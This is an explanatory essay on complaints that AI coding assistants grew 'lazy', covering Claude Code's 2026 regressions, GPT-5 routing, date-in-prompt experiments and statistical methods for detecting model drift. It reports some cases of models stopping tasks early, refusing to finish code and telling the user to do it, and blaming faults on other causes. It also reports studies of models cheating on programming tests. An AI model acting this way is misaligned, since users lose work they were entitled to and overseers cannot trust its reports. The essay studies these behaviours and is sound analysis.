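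### Which of the three made the model lazy

Only the change of default set the model to use less effort. If a user switched to high effort and got work that was missing at medium, the model had been lazy in the behavioral sense, but not in the full sense, because it had the excuse of working at the level Anthropic had set.

The memory bug doesn't fit either sense of "laziness" well. A model that repeats a step it has already taken uses more tokens, and it repeats the step because it lacks information. It would have done better with its history intact, but that history is part of the information it works from, so losing it is an obstacle. We would not call an employee lazy for repeating herself if someone kept shredding her notes.

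The word limit shortened the model's messages, as the operator wanted, but it also made the code worse. Anthropic does not explain why, though the report describes Opus 4.7's wordiness as making it "smarter on hard problems", and a model may use the text between tool calls to work out its next step. Since the models scored higher without the limit, the drop in code quality was a small shortfall in the behavioral sense, caused by an instruction that the model followed.

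### What users found in their logs

Some users had measured the decline themselves. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub, with data analysis by Ben Vanik, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). The analysis, published in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

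The model read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Vanik also wrote a script that made the model continue when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script intervened 173 times between 8 and 25 March.

InfoQ notes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's report. The dates match much less well, as the weekly figures show.

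| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort drops to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Memory bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The memory bug was present only in the last week of the logs, which end on 1 April, and the word limit came later. The analysis also estimates that the typical block of reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

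Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, suggested on Hacker News (as bcherny) that adaptive thinking might explain the earlier decline. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide how long to reason, and it became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report does not list it among the causes. If it was responsible, this part of the case comes closest to what users mean by laziness, because the model's own stopping policy determined how little it reasoned. But the launch also brought new weights. The early sessions may have used an earlier model, so some of the decline may come from differences between the two models.

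The logs have other weaknesses. They come from one user's projects, and Claude wrote the analysis. The early period contains only about 1,200 edits, judging by the percentages, compared with about 15,000 in the later one. Over the same time, Vanik also went from running at most three sessions at once to ten or more, across ten projects.

The script's 173 interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. The analysis contrasts them with none before 8 March, but Vanik added each phrase after an incident, so there may have been none earlier only because the script did not exist yet. In the largest category, with 73 cases, the model blamed a fault on something other than its own changes, and the model may sometimes have been right. Only 18 cases involved stopping early.

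In some logged replies, the model calls its own work "lazy and wrong". The analysis treats these replies as the model recognizing that it had cut corners. However, they came after the user objected, and a model may simply agree with a user who objects.

### Bugs and routing in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar dispute the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in response quality in August and early September to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of those requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of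 server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third could exclude the most probable next token. These bugs made answers worse without any instruction to the model to do less, so a user who called the answers lazy would have been right that something was wrong but mistaken about the cause.

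When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users assumed it was a single model. In ChatGPT it was several models, some weaker and cheaper than others, with a router choosing among them (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). The day after the launch, Altman wrote that the router had been out of service for part of the previous day and that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust how the router chose and to make it clearer which model was answering.

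If a router sends a hard question to a small model, that model may be doing all it can, in which case it is not lazy even in the behavioral sense. The user still gets less than the product could provide, and the product's name does not show that a smaller model answered.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing harder questions to reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost-cutting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasizes that people have learned to expect faster products to be better. Both explanations could be true, since the fastest model was also the cheapest.

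### Medium effort as the default again

Anthropic later set the default effort level for Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, whereas Opus 5 and earlier Opus models default to high. The *Effort* page warns developers that a request with no effort setting will run one level lower than before. A developer who had left effort unset and changed only the model name would therefore also have lowered the effort level.

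This does not mean that Opus 5.5 does less work by default than Opus 5, because effort levels are not a common scale across models. Anthropic recommends testing them again on each new model. According to the same page, Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at their second-highest setting. OpenAI has changed the model and the effort level at the same time. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026, a default preset may now give some subscribers GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

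Anthropic also acknowledges in its documentation that a lower effort setting can produce the behavior people complain about. At low effort and with long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. A developer who sees this can try a higher setting before looking for a flaw in the model.

### Whether companies cut quality to save money

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse on purpose. The company had a motive. It told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Heavy subscribers can also use far more than they pay for. Vanik estimates that his usage in March would have cost $42,121 at API prices, while his subscriptions cost $400.

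All three changes in Anthropic's report were also meant to save time or tokens. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny attributed the lower default to feedback that Claude was using too many tokens, while the later report emphasizes long waits. The two reasons are compatible, and shorter reasoning would have eased the load on the company's servers whatever the reason.

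The documents do not show a secret plan to lower quality. Anthropic announced the lower default, and the memory bug probably increased the company's costs. By 23 April, Anthropic had given Opus 4.7 a default one level above "high", which is hard to reconcile with a simple policy of rationing.

The logs are also inconclusive about whether Anthropic shortened reasoning when its servers were busy. If it did, the reasoning blocks should be shorter at busy times. After 8 March, the typical block was longer in Pacific working hours (about 589 characters) than off-peak (485), although two of the lowest figures came at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. The analysis attributes this unevenness to rationing, but other differences between daytime and evening work could also explain it.

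Anthropic's denials are narrower than they may seem. In 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Yet it lowered Claude Code's default effort to make it faster, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. Users and Anthropic may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to call the change intentional degradation.

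The companies are also reporting on themselves. Outsiders can check release notes and default settings, but not the internal tests or how the servers allocate reasoning. On Hacker News, some people who used Claude through other companies' software reported a similar decline, though they gave no measurements. None of the three changes would explain that decline if the API was unaffected. Vanik wrote in the same discussion that his trouble had continued at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, and he blamed a hidden limit on subscriptions. Running the same tasks through a subscription and through the API, with identical settings, would test that claim.

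## Whether models imitate people who slow down

A model might do less work because the prompt suggests a tired, hurried or careless writer, even if the model's weights and the product haven't changed. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, who differ in how thorough they are. To predict that text well, the model has to pick up signs of who is writing and continue in the same manner.

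Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, gave CIO Dive the example of physics, which both professors and schoolchildren write about online. He said that asking a model to answer as an expert leads it to match the experts' text, which can measurably improve its answers. Signs of a careless writer could make its answers worse in the same way.

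A simplified formula for the chance of a complete answer makes the idea more precise:

P(complete) = P(careful) × P(complete if careful) + P(hurried) × P(complete if hurried)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful writers finish 95 percent of their answers and hurried writers 60 percent, and that the model initially gives a 10 percent probability that the writer is hurried. It then finishes 91.5 percent of its answers. If the prompt contains a sloppy comment that hurried writers are four times as likely to leave, that probability rises to about 31 percent and the share of finished answers falls to about 84 percent. A December date is much weaker evidence, because careful people also write in December. If the ratio of hurried to careful writing were 10 percent higher that month, the share of finished answers would fall only to 91.2 percent.

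OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, gave evidence that strong cues in the prompt can produce such an effect. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, even when instructed to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models, which are generally better at programming, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. However, Codex was trained mainly to continue code. Post-training makes current assistants behave more consistently, and the effect on them may be much smaller. Buggy code is also not much shorter than correct code, so Codex saved no work by imitating careless examples.

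### The December test

In December 2023, while OpenAI was looking into the complaints about GPT-4, one user on X wondered whether a model that is given the date and imitates people might be less useful during winter in the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo. He asked the model through the API to program a machine-learning task without libraries, using one system prompt with a date in May and another with a date in December.

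Willison preserves his results. The mean answer length was 4,298 with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt, over 477 answers each. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, by the Ximalaya Technology Team, gives these lengths in characters. A t-test, which compares the difference between two means with the difference that chance would typically produce, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so a difference this large would be extremely unlikely if the date had no effect.

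Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test was invalid because the answer lengths were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no statistically significant difference. The Ximalaya Technology Team describes what is probably the same attempt, with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089, but calls the test a t-test.

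Press reports disagree about other attempts to reproduce Lynch's results. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* calls the results inconclusive but says they "were independently reproduced", while CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble reproducing them.

Arawjo's objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds. The test needs the means to be roughly normal, and means of 477 answers usually are, even when individual lengths are not. His failure to find a difference is also weak evidence, as some arithmetic on Lynch's figures shows:

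1. The difference between the means is 212 characters. A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 5.18 standard errors, so one standard error is about 41 characters.
2. With 477 answers per group, the standard error is the standard deviation times √(2/477). The standard deviation of the lengths is therefore about 630 characters.
3. With 80 answers per group, the standard error rises to 630 × √(2/80), or about 100 characters.
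4. A true difference of 212 characters would then be about 2.12 standard errors, barely above the usual threshold of 1.96. The test would detect it only about 56 percent of the time.

So even if Lynch was right, a replication of this size had a 44 percent chance of missing the effect. With about 190 answers per month, it would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the lengths varied as much as in Lynch's data, a p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a difference of about 170 characters, which is close to his 212. But it is unclear from the account which month had the longer answers, and a difference that size, with a standard error of 100, is compatible with no effect.

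### One task and one pair of dates

A more serious objection is that Lynch used only one task and one pair of dates. His result is evidence that these two prompts produced answers of different average length, but it does not show that the season was the reason, because any other change of wording might have had a similar effect.

Suppose that every date shifts the average length of answers to a given task by a random amount, typically 5 percent up or down. The average lengths for two dates would then typically differ by about 7 percent, so Lynch's difference of 5 percent would be unremarkable. Collecting more answers to the same task with the same dates would not help, because it would only measure the same random difference more precisely. Averaging over 100 tasks would reduce that difference to about 0.7 percent, if the shifts were independent from task to task. A test of the December hypothesis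 therefore needs many tasks, several dates in each month and some unrelated changes of wording for comparison.

Zaharia suggested that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May, but he also thought the difference was small enough to be chance. Given Lynch's p-value, random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the difference, but it is entirely possible that the chosen task and dates happened to produce one.

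Even if the effect is real, it is too small to explain the complaints. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports a 5 percent difference in length. If the lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the month made no difference. A user comparing two answers would hardly notice this, and users were complaining about much larger omissions. Many of the complaints also date from November.

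### Tests with many dates

Researchers have since tested many more dates, because the date in a system prompt can change evaluation results. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions that didn't depend on the date, using dates throughout 2024 and keeping everything else fixed. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy averaged 2.5 percentage points higher on the best date than on the worst. The gap was larger when models had to write more, averaging 4.8 points in programming and 7.8 in mathematics. Longer answers give the date more opportunity to affect the result, because an early difference in wording can lead a model into a different line of reasoning.

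If models had learned from people to slow down in December, different models' accuracy should fall in the same weeks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared every pair of models on the multiple-choice questions in each of three benchmarks. A given date shifted both models' accuracy in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Individual models also did not score higher on the same dates across benchmarks.

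They also compared the date with ordinary changes of wording. On one model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy varied as much across six versions of the system prompt as it did across the dates of a whole year. Changing the user's stated location had a similar effect. The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones the model was unsure of. It gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42 percent on those questions and 84 percent on the rest. A small change anywhere in the prompt can change such an uncertain answer, even if the model isn't imitating a tired writer.

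These results are evidence against a seasonal loss of accuracy, but they are less informative about whether models leave out parts of an answer. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which leaves nothing to skip. The comparison between models also did not include the longer programming and mathematics tasks.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured how answer length changes with the date in the prompt. The study ran six models on four benchmarks and always took the most probable next token, so that rerunning a prompt with the same date reproduced the answer exactly. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, the length of an answer changed by an average of 5 percent for Mistral-24B, 11 or 12 percent for the two Llama models and one from IBM, and 27 percent for SmolLM3-3B. This measure differs from Lynch's because it counts longer and shorter answers alike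 instead of comparing monthly averages. Still, the results suggest that a 5 percent change on a single task is ordinary.

In the typical combination of model and benchmark, 6.6 percent of questions switched between right and wrong when the date changed, but most of these switches canceled out, so overall accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. Advancing the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of questions, about as many as changing how many prompts the software processed at once.

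The month did matter for the two Llama models. January dates changed the predictions of the smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B, five times as much as its median date did, and December dates about twice as much. This pattern fits the winter hypothesis, but it could also arise because the researchers measured all changes from a July baseline, and January is the month furthest from July. The Llama system prompt also lists December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, which might give the surrounding months a special effect. Zahran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations without a second baseline.

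A changed prediction is also not necessarily worse. Of the 48 dates that the researchers selected for changing the Llama models' predictions most, 40 fell in mid-December or mid-January. None caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The largest loss was 6.2 points, on 15 December 2024, when eight right answers became wrong and two wrong ones became right. With 96 questions per benchmark, the test could have missed a small effect, and on two benchmarks the selected dates lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy somewhat more than random dates did.

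The year mattered more than the month for Mistral-24B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, while SmolLM3-3B showed no clear pattern. These results are hard to reconcile with a slowdown learned from people, since the models were presumably trained on much of the same web text.

### Dates that make a model refuse

Some dates make a model do much less, but for reasons unrelated to the season. Zahran and colleagues searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the dates that changed the models' output most. With the date 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on general-knowledge questions. It answered 36 of the 96 questions correctly under the ordinary date but incorrectly under this one, and an automatic search for typical refusal phrases flagged 33 of those 36 incorrect answers as refusals. One reply stated that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 and that the year was 3846.

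Llama-3.2-3B scored 18.8 points lower on the same benchmark when its system prompt gave a date in 1941. The loss disappeared when the researchers changed the stated knowledge cutoff to 1900, before that date. Many of the model's refusals consisted only of "I can't help with that." The likely cause was a conflict between the two dates in the system prompt, but a user who saw only that reply to an easy question might well call the model lazy.

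A date can also make a model write so much that it never gives a final answer. On a benchmark of instructions, changing the date to 2 February 2024 raised the number of gpt-oss-20B's responses without a final answer from 28 to 42 out of 96, because the model kept generating text without finishing. The difference had only borderline statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from a model imitating someone on holiday.

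### Changes on the real calendar

Lynch changed the date in the prompt, but users notice changes between real days, when many other things can change too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same kinds of questions every day and also asked when its knowledge ended. Its comments averaged 71.0 characters on the 23 days when it answered January 2026, and 82.5 characters, about 16 percent more, on the six days in September when it answered August 2026.

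On one day in the middle of those six, the model went back to answering January. Its comments returned to their usual length that day and grew longer again the next. This suggests that the service was sometimes running a different version of the model, though comments were also long on three other days. In percentage terms, the difference in comment length is about three times as large as Lynch's, and the season cannot explain it.

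*Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) reports a pattern that more closely resembles human fatigue. But people's use of online services also follows daily and weekly cycles, so server demand could produce the same pattern. An experimenter could distinguish imitation from server demand by stating a false day and time in the prompt. If performance followed the stated time, that would support imitation, but if it followed the real time, the cause would lie in the service.

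### Hurry and homework

Other cues are more closely connected to work than the month is. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The model tended to underestimate how much room it had left. Cognition reduced the problem by giving the model a much larger context limit and then stopping well short of it.

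This is better evidence than the December test because the cue has an obvious connection to the behavior, and the remedy changed the apparent limit without making the task easier. The behavior fits imitation, since people rush and cut corners near a deadline, but it also fits a policy learned by reward. A model that runs out of room before it answers usually gets no reward in training, so training favors finishing early when space is short. On either explanation, the model misjudges the remaining space, which excuses it in the same sense that a fast watch excuses an employee who leaves an hour early.

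In March 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its assistant had stopped after several hundred lines and told him to write the rest himself so that he would understand the code. Experienced programmers often give beginners this advice on forums, and a model trained on many such exchanges may reproduce it. If so, the model was imitating a strict teacher, not necessarily a lazy person. But this is a single report, and an instruction in the product or a software fault could have produced the same reply. Users complained of similar behavior in 2023. According to CIO Dive, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told his followers that GPT-4 could still carry out tasks but prompted users to do the work.

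### Tips and threats

If a model imitates the people whose writing it was trained on, it should write more when the prompt describes a situation where people try harder. This is one reason users have offered models money. CIO Dive mentions a user who got longer answers by promising a tip, and Semafor wrote that ChatGPT "definitely works better" when users tell it to take a breath or claim to have no hands. But a similar appeal lowered the score on Aider's coding test.

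Researchers at Wharton tested tips and threats more systematically in 2025 on difficult multiple-choice questions. They found no reliable benefit on average, although a particular threat or offer could noticeably raise or lower the success rate on a single question. In the tests of dates, too, many individual answers changed while the average stayed much the same. A user who gets a better answer after offering a tip may therefore have seen an effect of the wording that would not carry over to the next request.

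Hagendorff (2024) had already warned that research on language model behavior risked a replication crisis, and supported the warning with replication experiments that tested popular prompting techniques, including emotional appeals, on six models.

The Wharton result concerns accuracy on questions with short answers, so it does not rule out that models imitate people who leave work undone. A better test would offer a tip for sorting 200 messages and count how many the model sorted, but the result would still be hard to interpret. If the model sorted more messages when offered a tip, the reward could have overcome its reluctance, or the model could have been continuing the text as a well-paid person would. If it sorted no more, it could still be reluctant, since a lazy worker who never receives the promised tips has no reason to respond to them.

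### Looking inside the model

Changing a prompt cannot reveal whether a model has anything like a state of hurry or reluctance. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers addressed a related question by looking for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to concepts of emotion. Strengthening the pattern for desperation affected how emotional the model's writing sounded and also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The researchers did not conclude that the model felt desperate.

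This supports the idea that a model can use what it has learned about human emotions to produce its own behavior. It is only indirect evidence about laziness, because cheating on an impossible task is different from leaving a possible one unfinished. A direct experiment would look for a pattern corresponding to boredom or reluctance, strengthen it, and count how many items the model skipped in long lists. The experimenter would also need to rule out an aversion to length alone.

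Other work from Anthropic in 2026 proposes that a model learns to portray many characters from its initial training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. One piece of evidence is that training a model to cheat on programming tasks also made it behave badly in unrelated situations. This other bad behavior largely disappeared when the developers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, plausibly because cheating on request doesn't suggest a dishonest character the way cheating against instructions does.

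A model trained on unfinished lists might learn only to stop early in lists, or it might learn to be the kind of assistant that leaves work undone. By the same reasoning, the second habit should spread to other tasks, and telling the model during training to leave the lists unfinished should prevent that. The researchers who trained Qwen3-8B to abandon lists could test both predictions.

### Whether an imitated slacker is lazy

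A model may leave out half a program because the prompt resembles the work of a careless programmer. This is lazy in the behavioral sense if the model would have finished the program after a cleaner prompt. But the cause is the match with the context, which doesn't involve avoiding effort. Similarly, an actor playing a lazy porter may work hard at the part, and we don't call him lazy for dropping the suitcases on stage. The model's omission differs in that it affects a user who needed the program. The same process would lead the model to write at great length if the prompt resembled the work of a long-winded programmer.

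This suggests a way to distinguish imitation from an aversion to effort. A model imitating a slacker should produce a slacker's excuses, complaints and postponements, even when these take more tokens than the work itself. A model averse to effort would have no reason to include them. Imitation should also stop when the user removes the cues that prompted it, for instance by starting a new conversation with a carefully written request, while an aversion should persist across contexts.

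The distinction would matter much less if post-training made the slacker the model's normal character. A model that then avoided demanding work whatever the prompt could have a functional aversion to effort, even though it had learned the behavior by imitation. Neither the December test nor the cases of hurry come close to showing this. In both, the supposed laziness depends on a particular cue, so "portrays laziness" is the more accurate description even if imitation was the cause.

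## Mistaken reports, and how to tell the explanations apart

Users can become convinced that a model has got lazier when neither the model nor the product has changed, because they judge its responses against expectations that can rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a declining product and rising standards would lead to the same complaints.

### How an unchanged model can seem worse

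Chance alone produces many apparent declines. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of a user's requests and she makes 20 a week. She should expect four failures a week, but in about 3 weeks out of 100 she will get eight or more. Among 100,000 such users, about 3,200 would get eight or more failures in any given week, and they have more reason to post about it than users who had an unusually good week.

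Users also give a model harder tasks as they grow more confident in it. A model that finishes 95 percent of short jobs and 70 percent of long ones will finish 92.5 percent of a user's jobs if one in ten is long. If half are long, it will finish only 82.5 percent, and the failure rate will have more than doubled.

Something like this may have contributed to complaints in autumn 2025 about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that users were connecting more tools to the agent, and that more sessions ran long enough to need "compaction", in which the model replaces the conversation with its own summary. Performance fell with each compaction in a session. Engineers found no single large fault, but they did find smaller ones, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25 percent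 of sessions.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tested how well models perform as people's requests change. It compared models trained on data from an earlier period with models trained on data from the same period as the test. The longer the gap between the two periods, the more often GPT-4o preferred the newer model's answers. This shows that the older model did worse relative to a newer one, but its own answers may have been no worse than before.

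Another possible explanation is fading novelty, which Willison suspected in 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzes 1,260,967 votes that people cast between May 2023 and August 2024 and concludes that their standards rose. The models stayed the same, and the voters did not know which ones they were judging. But standards can rise while a product also declines, so an average trend among voters cannot show that any particular complaint is mistaken.

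Complaints also lead other people to look for faults. Someone who has just read that a model is lazy will notice a placeholder that she might have filled in without thinking a week earlier. Companies can add to this effect. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI made its feedback command easier to use and publicized it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The number of reports during such a campaign is weak evidence of whether the product is getting worse.

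### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to support the view that GPT-4 was getting worse. It compared the model's March and June versions. In the paper's later revision, the March version was right 84.0 percent of the time when asked whether a number was prime, and the June version 51.1 percent. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version left out the step-by-step working that the prompt requested. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent.

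Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behavior does not mean it has lost capability. A model gets its abilities from the expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat, but they regularly change how it responds through cheaper later training. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. The prime test, as first published, contained only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so each did well only on the numbers that matched its usual answer.

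The revision supports Narayanan and Kapoor on code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 percent in March. It supports them less on primes, where the March version scored 84 percent on a revised test of 500 primes and 500 composites. That score is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they excluded composites with a factor below 30, which left only about one in 20 of the composites in that range. The March version could apparently recognize composites with small factors and guessed on the rest.

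The June version's four-character answers look like laziness in the behavioral sense, since the model skipped work the user had asked for and did worse. But to call this a shortfall, someone would have to get the right answers from the same version with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor later summarized their view as "no evidence of capability degradation" and wrote that eliciting the capability required slightly different prompts. That is plausible for the code, but they had argued that none of the versions really did the work on the prime test.

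People still cite the disputed study as evidence of decline. *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a cheap daily test of language models, gives the fall from 84 to 51 percent as an example of degradation. Zou himself told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say whether such a model is getting better or worse in general.

### Why impressions and small tests both fail

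A real decline can be too small for anyone to notice reliably. If success falls from 80 to 77 percent, a user with 20 requests a week gets, on average, one extra failure every 12 days or so. The number of trials needed on each side of a comparison is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a fall from 80 to 77 percent:

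n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

At 20 requests a week, our user would need almost three years of requests on each side of the comparison. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent takes only about 80 requests on each side.

Suppose a company runs 500 trials of each version and finds no significant difference. That result would occur about 79 percent of the time if success had fallen by three points, and 95 percent of the time if nothing had changed. Someone who thought the complaint had a 50 percent chance of being right should therefore lower that only to about 45 percent. With 2,900 trials of each version, the same result would lower it to about 17 percent.

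Even a large test can miss a fault if it leaves out the conditions that cause it. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 turned out to be well-founded, although Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. In the 2025 case, Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that its tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

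The Codex investigation seems to have missed a fault too, although OpenAI had tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onward. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traces the fault to version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported it with a reproduction in January 2026 and says it was fixed the next day. This is one developer's account of his own discovery, and the fault may explain few of the complaints.

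Independent trackers try to replace impressions with daily measurements. One of them, described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day and combines the results by week and month. For an agent that succeeds about 55 percent of the time, chance can move a day's score by 14 points either way and a week's score, based on 350 tasks, by about 5.

Brown reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell from a baseline of about 65 percent to about 52 percent over roughly a week, while three versions of Codex stayed between 54 and 58 percent. He calls the fall statistically significant but does not give the number of tasks per day. With 50 tasks, one day at 52 percent would be a borderline result, and checking 95 days against a 5 percent threshold should produce about five false alarms. A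 week of low scores would be better evidence than a single day. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, so he benefits if people worry about drift.

Trackers based on ratings have a different weakness. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) presents one that asks programmers to rate their coding agent's work after a session. The tracker covers real work that benchmarks leave out, but its scores would fall if programmers became harder to please.

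Another method detects changes without judging any answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned, at a cost of about 14 cents a year. The study checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details when contacted, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method can show that a service changed on a certain day, but not that the model now does less.

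Averages can also hide what happened to a particular user. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compared a model with a compressed copy that stored each weight in four bits. On about 25,000 questions, 1,816 right answers became wrong and 1,378 wrong ones became right. More than one answer in eight had switched, yet accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. A milder compression switched almost 9 percent of answers with no loss of accuracy. A user could therefore be right that a favorite request stopped working even if the company was right that the average had barely moved.

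Failure to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence against it, unless the test was large and included the kind of request that failed. The complaint alone is also weak evidence, so finding out what happened requires an experiment.

### Seven steps

Each step changes one thing, so that a difference in the results has few possible causes.

1. Save the failing request, with its files, the earlier conversation, the model name, the settings and the time. Decide now what will count as complete, preferably something a program can count, such as the number of items finished.

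2. Repeat the request many times in fresh sessions. Comparing one half of these runs with the other shows how much results differ by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a comparison a null test, because the true difference is zero. A hundred runs of one request show only how the model handles that request, so a claim about a kind of task needs many different requests.

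3. Ask explicitly for the full work, for example by giving the number of items and forbidding omissions. If the model then finishes, the earlier answer was a shortfall.

4. Fix the model version and compare the product with the API, first with both at their default settings. Use a dated version, if there is one, instead of a general label. A gap implicates the product, but the absence of a gap does not clear the company. The 2025 bugs also affected Anthropic's own API, and a user could have learned more by trying the same model on Amazon's service, where misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

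5. Vary only the effort setting. A change in the model may be visible at one setting and hidden at another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers hardly changed until 90 percent of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

6. Vary only the date, the tone or the quality of the surrounding text. Include some unrelated changes of wording for comparison, since the December test showed how easily one pair of prompts can mislead.

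7. Run the request on an earlier version, or compare with saved results. This is the only step that tests whether the model has become lazier, as opposed to having always been like this.

Runs under different conditions should alternate, because otherwise the effect of a busy hour on the servers could be mistaken for the effect of a setting. The table lists each explanation's predictions from the second step on.

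| Step | Learned brevity | Product change | Imitation | Mistaken impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Often incomplete | Often incomplete, perhaps only at some times or for some accounts | Often incomplete while the cue is present | Rarely incomplete, or as often as it always was |
| Ask for full work | Usually better, if the model has learned a longer style | Better if an instruction caused it; no better if a cap or lost context did | May improve, because the wording is also a cue | Little change |
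| Product against API | Same | Product worse, unless the change also reached the API | Same if the full prompt is the same | Same |
| Raise effort | May improve somewhat | Much better if a lower default was the cause | Uncertain | Little change |
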